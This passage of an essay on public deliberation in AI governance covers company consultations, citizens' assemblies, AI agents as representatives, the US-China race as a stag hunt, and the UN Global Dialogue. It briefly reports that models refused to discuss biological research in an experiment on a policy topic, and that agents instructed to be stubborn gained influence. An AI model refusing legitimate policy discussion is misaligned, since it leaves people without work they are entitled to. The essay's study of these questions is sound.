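| Six companies, 2025 | 503 | Yes | None named |

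Surprisingly, the exercises without discussion had the clearest effects. This may be because they produced material that staff could fit into an existing document, as the Information Commissioner's Office juries did in Britain. Meta's polls produced percentages on broad proposals, which product teams still had to interpret. With only five cases, this explanation is a guess, and it does not show which exercise produced the best judgements.

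Critics object that a company chooses the questions and can reject the answers, which makes participation-washing easy. Companies did choose the questions. Meta selected the countries and the subject of its 2023 forum, and OpenAI selected the requests. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the joint forum took up questions that the industry was already considering. Participants in Anthropic's experiment could add ideas, but the instructions asked only for principles about a chatbot's behaviour.

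Meta could have asked the public harder questions under its own criteria. The company says a suitable topic is significant for society, involves tough trade-offs and affects more than one product. The question of whether to publish the weights of its most capable models would have met all three. Meta was making that choice in 2023, while participants in its forum discussed whether chatbots should be humanlike and whether people should have romantic relationships with them.

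A veto is less objectionable in itself. Elected governments also keep the right to reject a panel's advice, and OpenAI had a good safety reason for rejecting tailored political content. Making participants' preferences binding would have loosened the rules. But voters can remove a government that uses its veto badly, whereas the public can do little about a company that does so except switch to a competitor.

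A better test is whether a company has accepted advice that went against its commercial interests. None of the documented changes seems to have delayed a product or lost the company much revenue. The Spanish councils also favoured cheap proposals. Rose writes that many early exercises on AI were seen as "nice to have" and kept apart from core governance. This criticism deserves more weight because Rose helped to build Meta's programme and supports public participation.

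Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes limiting companies' veto over public input through a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of briefing. The council would choose three constitutions from candidates submitted by companies, researchers and public petitions. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. Companies could still refuse by forgoing those contracts. The outcome would depend heavily on the candidates, because the council could not draft its own, and companies would probably submit the most polished ones.

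### Release, risk limits and pace

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta consulted the public about what a model should say or do once people are using it. No company asked participants whether to release a model, how much risk of catastrophe to tolerate or how fast to develop more capable systems. Stelling and colleagues likewise found that hardly any company had sought outside input on its risk tolerance.

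OpenAI's exercise came closest, because some of its requests tested the limits on harmful answers. But OpenAI said it would be less likely to change a rule the higher it stood in the Model Spec's hierarchy. The rules at the top, which users and developers cannot override, include those meant to prevent contributions to catastrophe. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, covers the risks from frontier capabilities and the safeguards they require. Staff from across the company approve changes to the Model Spec, and the public gives feedback.

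Secrecy can explain only some of this. A company could keep its confidential information private and still ask participants how many deaths should count as a severe harm, or how long a delay they would accept for more testing.

Company leaders already answer for themselves whether AI's benefits justify some harm. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits and for people's agency. Altman may be right, but this is a judgement about values.

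Austin also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate incident reporting and testing before release. They modelled it on the American financial industry's self-regulator, which a government agency supervises, but no agency would supervise theirs. The new body will deal with the decisions that the companies' public exercises left out. A citizens' panel with a right to a formal response would fit naturally there, but Austin describes no such role for the public.

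*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development, independent of both AI companies and national governments. Its members could set their own agenda, so a company could not limit them to questions about how chatbots should behave. But no company would have agreed in advance to act on their recommendations, so the assembly would need governments or public pressure to make companies act.

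## Whether deliberation can match the speed and reach of frontier AI

A mini-public takes about half a year, so its advice on frontier AI can go out of date before anyone acts on it. It also usually draws its members from one country, so it represents only a few of the people a dangerous model could harm. Supporters of deliberation have proposed solutions to both problems, but nobody has yet tried them on a decision about frontier AI.

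### Which advice goes out of date

Some advice lasts much longer than the models it concerns. A panel's view of how much harm is tolerable still applies when a company releases a new model, and the British guidance that drew on the 2019 juries was still online more than seven years after they met. Advice about what a particular system should do becomes outdated sooner. In 2023, for example, Anthropic's moderators discarded a principle as irrelevant to chatbots, though it could apply to today's AI agents.

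This favours using panels to settle questions of value before anyone urgently needs the answer, as Xiyue proposes for emergencies.

DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that slowness may be part of deliberation's value, because it could slow things down just enough for decisions to gain legitimacy and take safety into account. This delay works where the law makes everybody wait, as it did with mitochondrial donation in Britain, but a company that needs no permission can release its model while a panel is still hearing witnesses.

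### Standing assemblies

A permanent assembly could answer faster than a new one. According to the OECD, panels average only 6.6 weeks between their first and last meetings, and much of the rest of the process is spent on preparation and recruitment. A body that already had members, staff and a budget could perhaps answer a question within two months.

The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that urges the British government to create a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. The recommendation came from a one-day "stakeholder assembly" of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, academia, civic groups and the wider public, rather than from members of the public chosen by lottery. It is good evidence that people who work with AI policy see a gap, but weak evidence that the public wants a standing assembly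 to fill it. The participants also had to cover skills, computing infrastructure and health data on the same day. They asked for the assembly to be properly resourced, but the university's account doesn't specify who would have to respond to it, or by when.

East Belgium's experience suggests this omission matters. It has a permanent system, yet its parliament took 16 months to adopt a final report on one assembly's recommendations, so faster deliberation would have saved little time. A standing assembly on AI would need a deadline for the authority as well as for its own members.

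Frazier's proposed council of 100 Americans would choose constitutions for AI models, which would normally last two years. If AI capabilities outgrew one of them sooner, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could recall the council and suggest amendments. This is sensible, because specialists can watch the technology more constantly than citizens can. But the same agency would probably help prepare the members' training materials, and it would assess the constitutions submitted to them. A council would find it hard to disagree with an agency that it depended on for its briefing, its options and the timing of its meetings.

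Another possibility is to use assemblies that already exist. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes the idea of an expert group funded to commission deliberation from them, such as asking a standing climate assembly to consider AI's environmental impact. This would save recruitment time but work only for questions close to what the assembly already does.

### Asking millions of people through chatbots

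In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore thinks that a worldwide round of face-to-face assemblies would be the right approach if there were a few years to spare, but that there may not be. She therefore proposes three stages, so that something is in place even if time runs out.

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months, keeping regional differences visible.
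2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global citizens' assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the text.

Some evidence suggests that the first two stages are feasible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online discussions. These exercises show that companies can collect views quickly and run discussions across borders, but not that a model can merge millions of conflicting answers into a text most people would accept. Anthropic's experiment with about 1,000 Americans, which Landemore cites as proof that the first stage can work, was far too small to show that either.

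Landemore acknowledges that the users of a few chatbots are not a representative sample of humanity, and that the models summarising their views are biased themselves. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with survey data from 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualist than any society surveyed. People without internet access, who number 2.2 billion according to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), would be left out of the first stage. Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. But those corrections often took more than a century, and she wants to start with chatbots because there may be only a few years.

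The first stage is also a consultation rather than a deliberation, because each person would talk only to a machine. That machine would belong to a company with a large stake in the answer to "who should govern AI?" Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft to put their disagreements on record, but she accepts that a few companies would still control the models.

### AI agents as representatives

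People could also have software deliberate for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They recruited 746 Americans through an online platform, with quotas for age, gender, race and politics. Each person went through three procedures in random order, each on a different AI safety topic. The task was always to divide a budget among four priorities. For AI and privacy, the priorities included consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance.

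| Procedure | What happened | Average satisfaction, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The person joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Representation | An AI agent interviewed the person, then spoke for them among other agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One model interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

People liked speaking for themselves in direct discussion best, then representation, then handing their views to a single model. They rated representation and the single model about equally fair. The researchers report that representation closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct discussion. That figure is consistent with their satisfaction questionnaire, but on the scale in the table, representation closed only a little over half of the gap.

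No participant in the experiment talked to another person. Even in the "direct" discussion, the other discussants were AI agents, and one participant complained that they were hard to keep up with. When the researchers asked how representation would compare with a discussion among people, opinion split evenly, but participants had to imagine the discussion among people. The results are therefore little evidence of whether agents could stand in for a citizens' jury. They also measure only how people felt about the procedure, not whether the budgets were good.

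Another experiment raises a problem of fairness. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented invented people, and measured how close the group's budget came to each person's preference. If someone wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10% and the group chose 25% for everything, the budgets would overlap by 80%, giving a score of 80 out of 100. An agent had more influence if its instructions told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its preferences in numbers. Agents also did better if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, while those running on Mistral Large did worst.

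In a citizens' assembly, a facilitator can ask a domineering member to let others speak. Organisers of a discussion between AI agents could limit message length and give everyone the same model, but they would find it harder to stop people from telling their agents to be stubborn. If everyone did this, stubbornness might no longer give anyone an advantage, but the agents might also deliberate much less. Four-fifths of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

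Agents may also agree too easily. The researchers first had them write rules for swarms of AI agents in 1,000 discussions. The agents agreed at the earliest possible point, so the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. Another 53 discussions failed because models refused to discuss biological research, which would be a problem in a debate about AI and biological weapons.

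In the most interesting use, which the experiment did not test, an agent might read confidential evidence about a model's dangers and argue on a citizen's behalf without revealing it. This could help lay panels take part in release decisions, which secrecy now keeps them out of. But the citizen would never see the evidence, so the agent would have to guess how it would have changed their mind. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents cautiously, to add to human participation and not replace it.

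### The AI race as a stag hunt

Even with faster methods, a national panel would have no power over foreign companies. Its own government might also reject a slower pace for fear that rivals would not slow down too. Landemore and Tang addressed this fear in September 2026, after unusual agreement in the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for models to improve more slowly and promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours, and Elon Musk said that Amodei was right.

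Landemore and Tang argue that the race will continue anyway. The US and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down first would give the other an advantage. American companies and officials use China as their main argument against binding rules at home, so the rivalry between the two countries keeps the companies racing.

Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, which takes its name from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare alone, which is a smaller but certain meal, and the stag then escapes. They would all prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after a hare. In Landemore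 and Tang's comparison, the stag is a pace slow enough to make frontier AI safe, and the hare is the lead that one country or company gains by racing.

The invented payoffs below show how this works for two countries. The first number in each cell is the value to the United States, and the second is the value to China.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
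| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the United States expects China to slow down, it should slow down too, because 4 is better than 3. If it expects China to race, it should race, because 2 is better than 0. Its choice therefore depends on how much it trusts China to slow down. If it puts the probability of that at p, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing down is better only if p is above two-thirds. At 50%, racing is better by 2.5 to 2, while at 80%, slowing down is better by 3.2 to 2.8. If something can raise either country's confidence in the other from 50% to 80%, that country will have reason to slow down without being forced.

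Landemore and Tang think this requires verification and a witness that every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, who could supply some of the verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so rival companies have little reason to trust their verdict, and rival governments have even less reason to. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of both companies and national governments.

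Verification would help even without a trusted witness. If the United States could detect cheating early and start racing again, its worst result might be 1.5 instead of 0, and it would need to be only one-third confident that China would slow down. Trust is harder with many players. Suppose six companies must all slow down, and each is 90% likely to do so. The chance that any one company's five rivals all keep their word is only 59%, which is below two-thirds.

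The weakest part of the argument is its payoffs. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the table would describe a prisoner's dilemma. Racing would then be better whatever the other country did, and an assurance that China was going to slow down would only make racing more tempting. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because it might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that thinks catastrophe unlikely, or expects its lead to become permanent, will disagree. Its behaviour so far doesn't show which game it thinks it is playing, because a distrustful player races in both. Its response to an offer of a slowdown that it could verify would be a better test.

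### Why anyone would heed a global assembly

Assembly members chosen by lottery could not tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model, so it is unclear what they would witness. They would have to rely on inspectors. The members could question the inspectors in public and decide what limits they should apply, which would at least take that choice away from the companies. But a government that doubted the inspectors' access or skill would hardly be reassured because 100 ordinary people had believed them. International inspectors already check nuclear material without the backing of a citizens' assembly.

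The American or Chinese government might also distrust the members. An assembly of 100 that matched the world's population would have about 17 members from China and 4 from the United States. The American government would probably object to those numbers, and might suspect that the Chinese members could not safely contradict their government. The Chinese government might distrust the organisers if most of them came from Western institutions. Giving the two countries the same number of seats might reassure them, but it would weaken the assembly's claim to represent humanity.

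Landemore's earlier essay gives some reasons why governments might comply with a global constitution for AI. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite even though no court can enforce it. A state that refused to take part could lose diplomatic credibility, favourable supplies of chips and access to joint safety research. She admits that none of this guarantees compliance and that many signatories violate the Declaration daily.

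These pressures would work best on middle-sized countries that depend on others for chips and models. They are much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips. The comparison with the Declaration also suggests that the process would be slow. The UN adopted the Declaration in 1948. In 1966 it adopted two treaties that gave much of the Declaration legal force, and these took effect only in 1976. A norm that takes 28 years to become binding would do little to slow the AI race within a few years, as critics of the race want.

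Companies may be easier to influence, at least those that already want to slow down. Amodei has spoken of "democratic coordination" on safety limits, and a chief executive could cite an assembly's recommendation when investors complained about a delay. Irish politicians used their assembly similarly before the abortion referendum. But this helps only willing companies, and in a stag hunt one unwilling company can be enough to frighten the others back into racing. Governments would have to bring that company into line, for example by refusing to buy from it, so the outcome would again depend on Washington and Beijing.

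A global assembly is at least feasible. Davies, in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, reports that the Global Citizens' Assembly brought together 100 people, chosen by lottery, for the COP30 climate conference. They spent more than 40 hours learning and produced recommendations. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, had already suggested that the same institution could counter the AI race. Davies presents the climate assembly as proof that such a body can connect with global decisions, but does not name a decision it changed.

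Supporters have yet to find political backing. In June 2023, Landemore, Sorota and Tang argued for lottery-chosen citizens in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern AI*, and Landemore and Tang were still looking for a convener more than three years later.

### The Citizens' Track and the UN

Landemore thinks the UN would be the natural convener, and it now has a forum on the subject. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025, and the forum first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Estimates of total attendance range from 2,200 (the co-chairs) to more than 4,200 (EJIL: Talk!, *Dialogue as Governance*, 2026).

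On the second day, a group of organisations launched the Citizens' Track on AI at a roundtable in the city. Connected by Data (2026) lists the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Geneva Graduate Institute among the organisers. Connected by Data, which also ran the People's Panel in Britain, is the interim secretariat. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises the campaign's white paper, which calls for many local "community assemblies", where people learn about AI and say what they want from it. It also calls for "docking points", places in official meetings where somebody has to hear the results. A docking point might be a slot on the main agenda, or a chance to comment before the agenda is fixed.

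The community assemblies would be looser than the mini-publics that have advised governments so far. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) gives a target of hundreds of assemblies, whose organisers would adapt recruitment, timing and discussion to local custom. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* places them between short community conversations and formal citizens' assemblies. Their looser format would make them cheap and quick to start in many countries at once, and more likely to reach people who never use AI. But without a lottery or a common procedure, it would be hard to say whom the combined results represented.

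The best evidence for the approach comes from Britain. In 2025 the Department for Education commissioned a discussion of generative AI in schools, with a toolkit for teachers to run it in their classrooms. More than 1,000 students took part over six weeks. Davies says they stressed the importance of keeping their relationships with teachers, and that the exercise led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. This is the organisers' own account, but the department had commissioned the advice and controlled the standards. The Information Commissioner's Office was in the same position with its juries, whereas the UN Dialogue controls no comparable document.

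Before the Geneva meeting, the campaign had asked the Dialogue to identify questions that needed wide public deliberation, invite assemblies around the world to discuss them, and hear the results in 2027. It also wanted someone to track how public input had shaped the discussions. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas where they saw views converging:

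- AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks
- the gaps between countries in computing power, skills and other resources
- human rights, and especially the protection of children
- international cooperation and "multistakeholder engagement"

Citizen deliberation is not one of the four. The closest phrase is "multistakeholder engagement", but in the UN that usually means engaging companies, campaigners, academics and technical bodies, and a government could do this without hearing from anyone chosen by lottery. A passing mention of citizen deliberation elsewhere in the summary would matter less, because the next co-chairs have to build on the four.

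Even organised groups found it hard to be heard. Five civil society coalitions complained in the read-out report that they had few opportunities to engage directly with governments. Participants at a meeting the day after the Dialogue said that nobody could see how stakeholders' contributions shaped the outcome. The written submissions suggest the same problem. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the organisers received more than 1,500, and that only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Gaps in countries' capacity became one of the four areas of convergence, but safety did not get its own. This is partly to be expected, since the summary covered what governments could agree on.

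Even if a global assembly could report to the Dialogue, it might achieve little. EJIL: Talk! found that states' statements said very little about a forum that could stop AI from endangering peace or security, and that access to the technology was the theme most likely to produce commitments. Brookings reports that the United States took part only at working level and that its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes agreement harder. An assembly that reported there on the pace of frontier AI would have a worldwide audience, but the two governments it most needed to persuade could hear the report without acting on it.

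The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, took up their posts on 16 October 2026, which left them six and a half months, about as long as an average mini-public takes. In September, the Citizens' Track on AI was still holding workshops to design the toolkit for its community assemblies. Local discussions could produce results by May if they run as quickly as the British classroom exercise did. A formal global assembly that began in December 2026 and took the usual time would report after the Dialogue ended.
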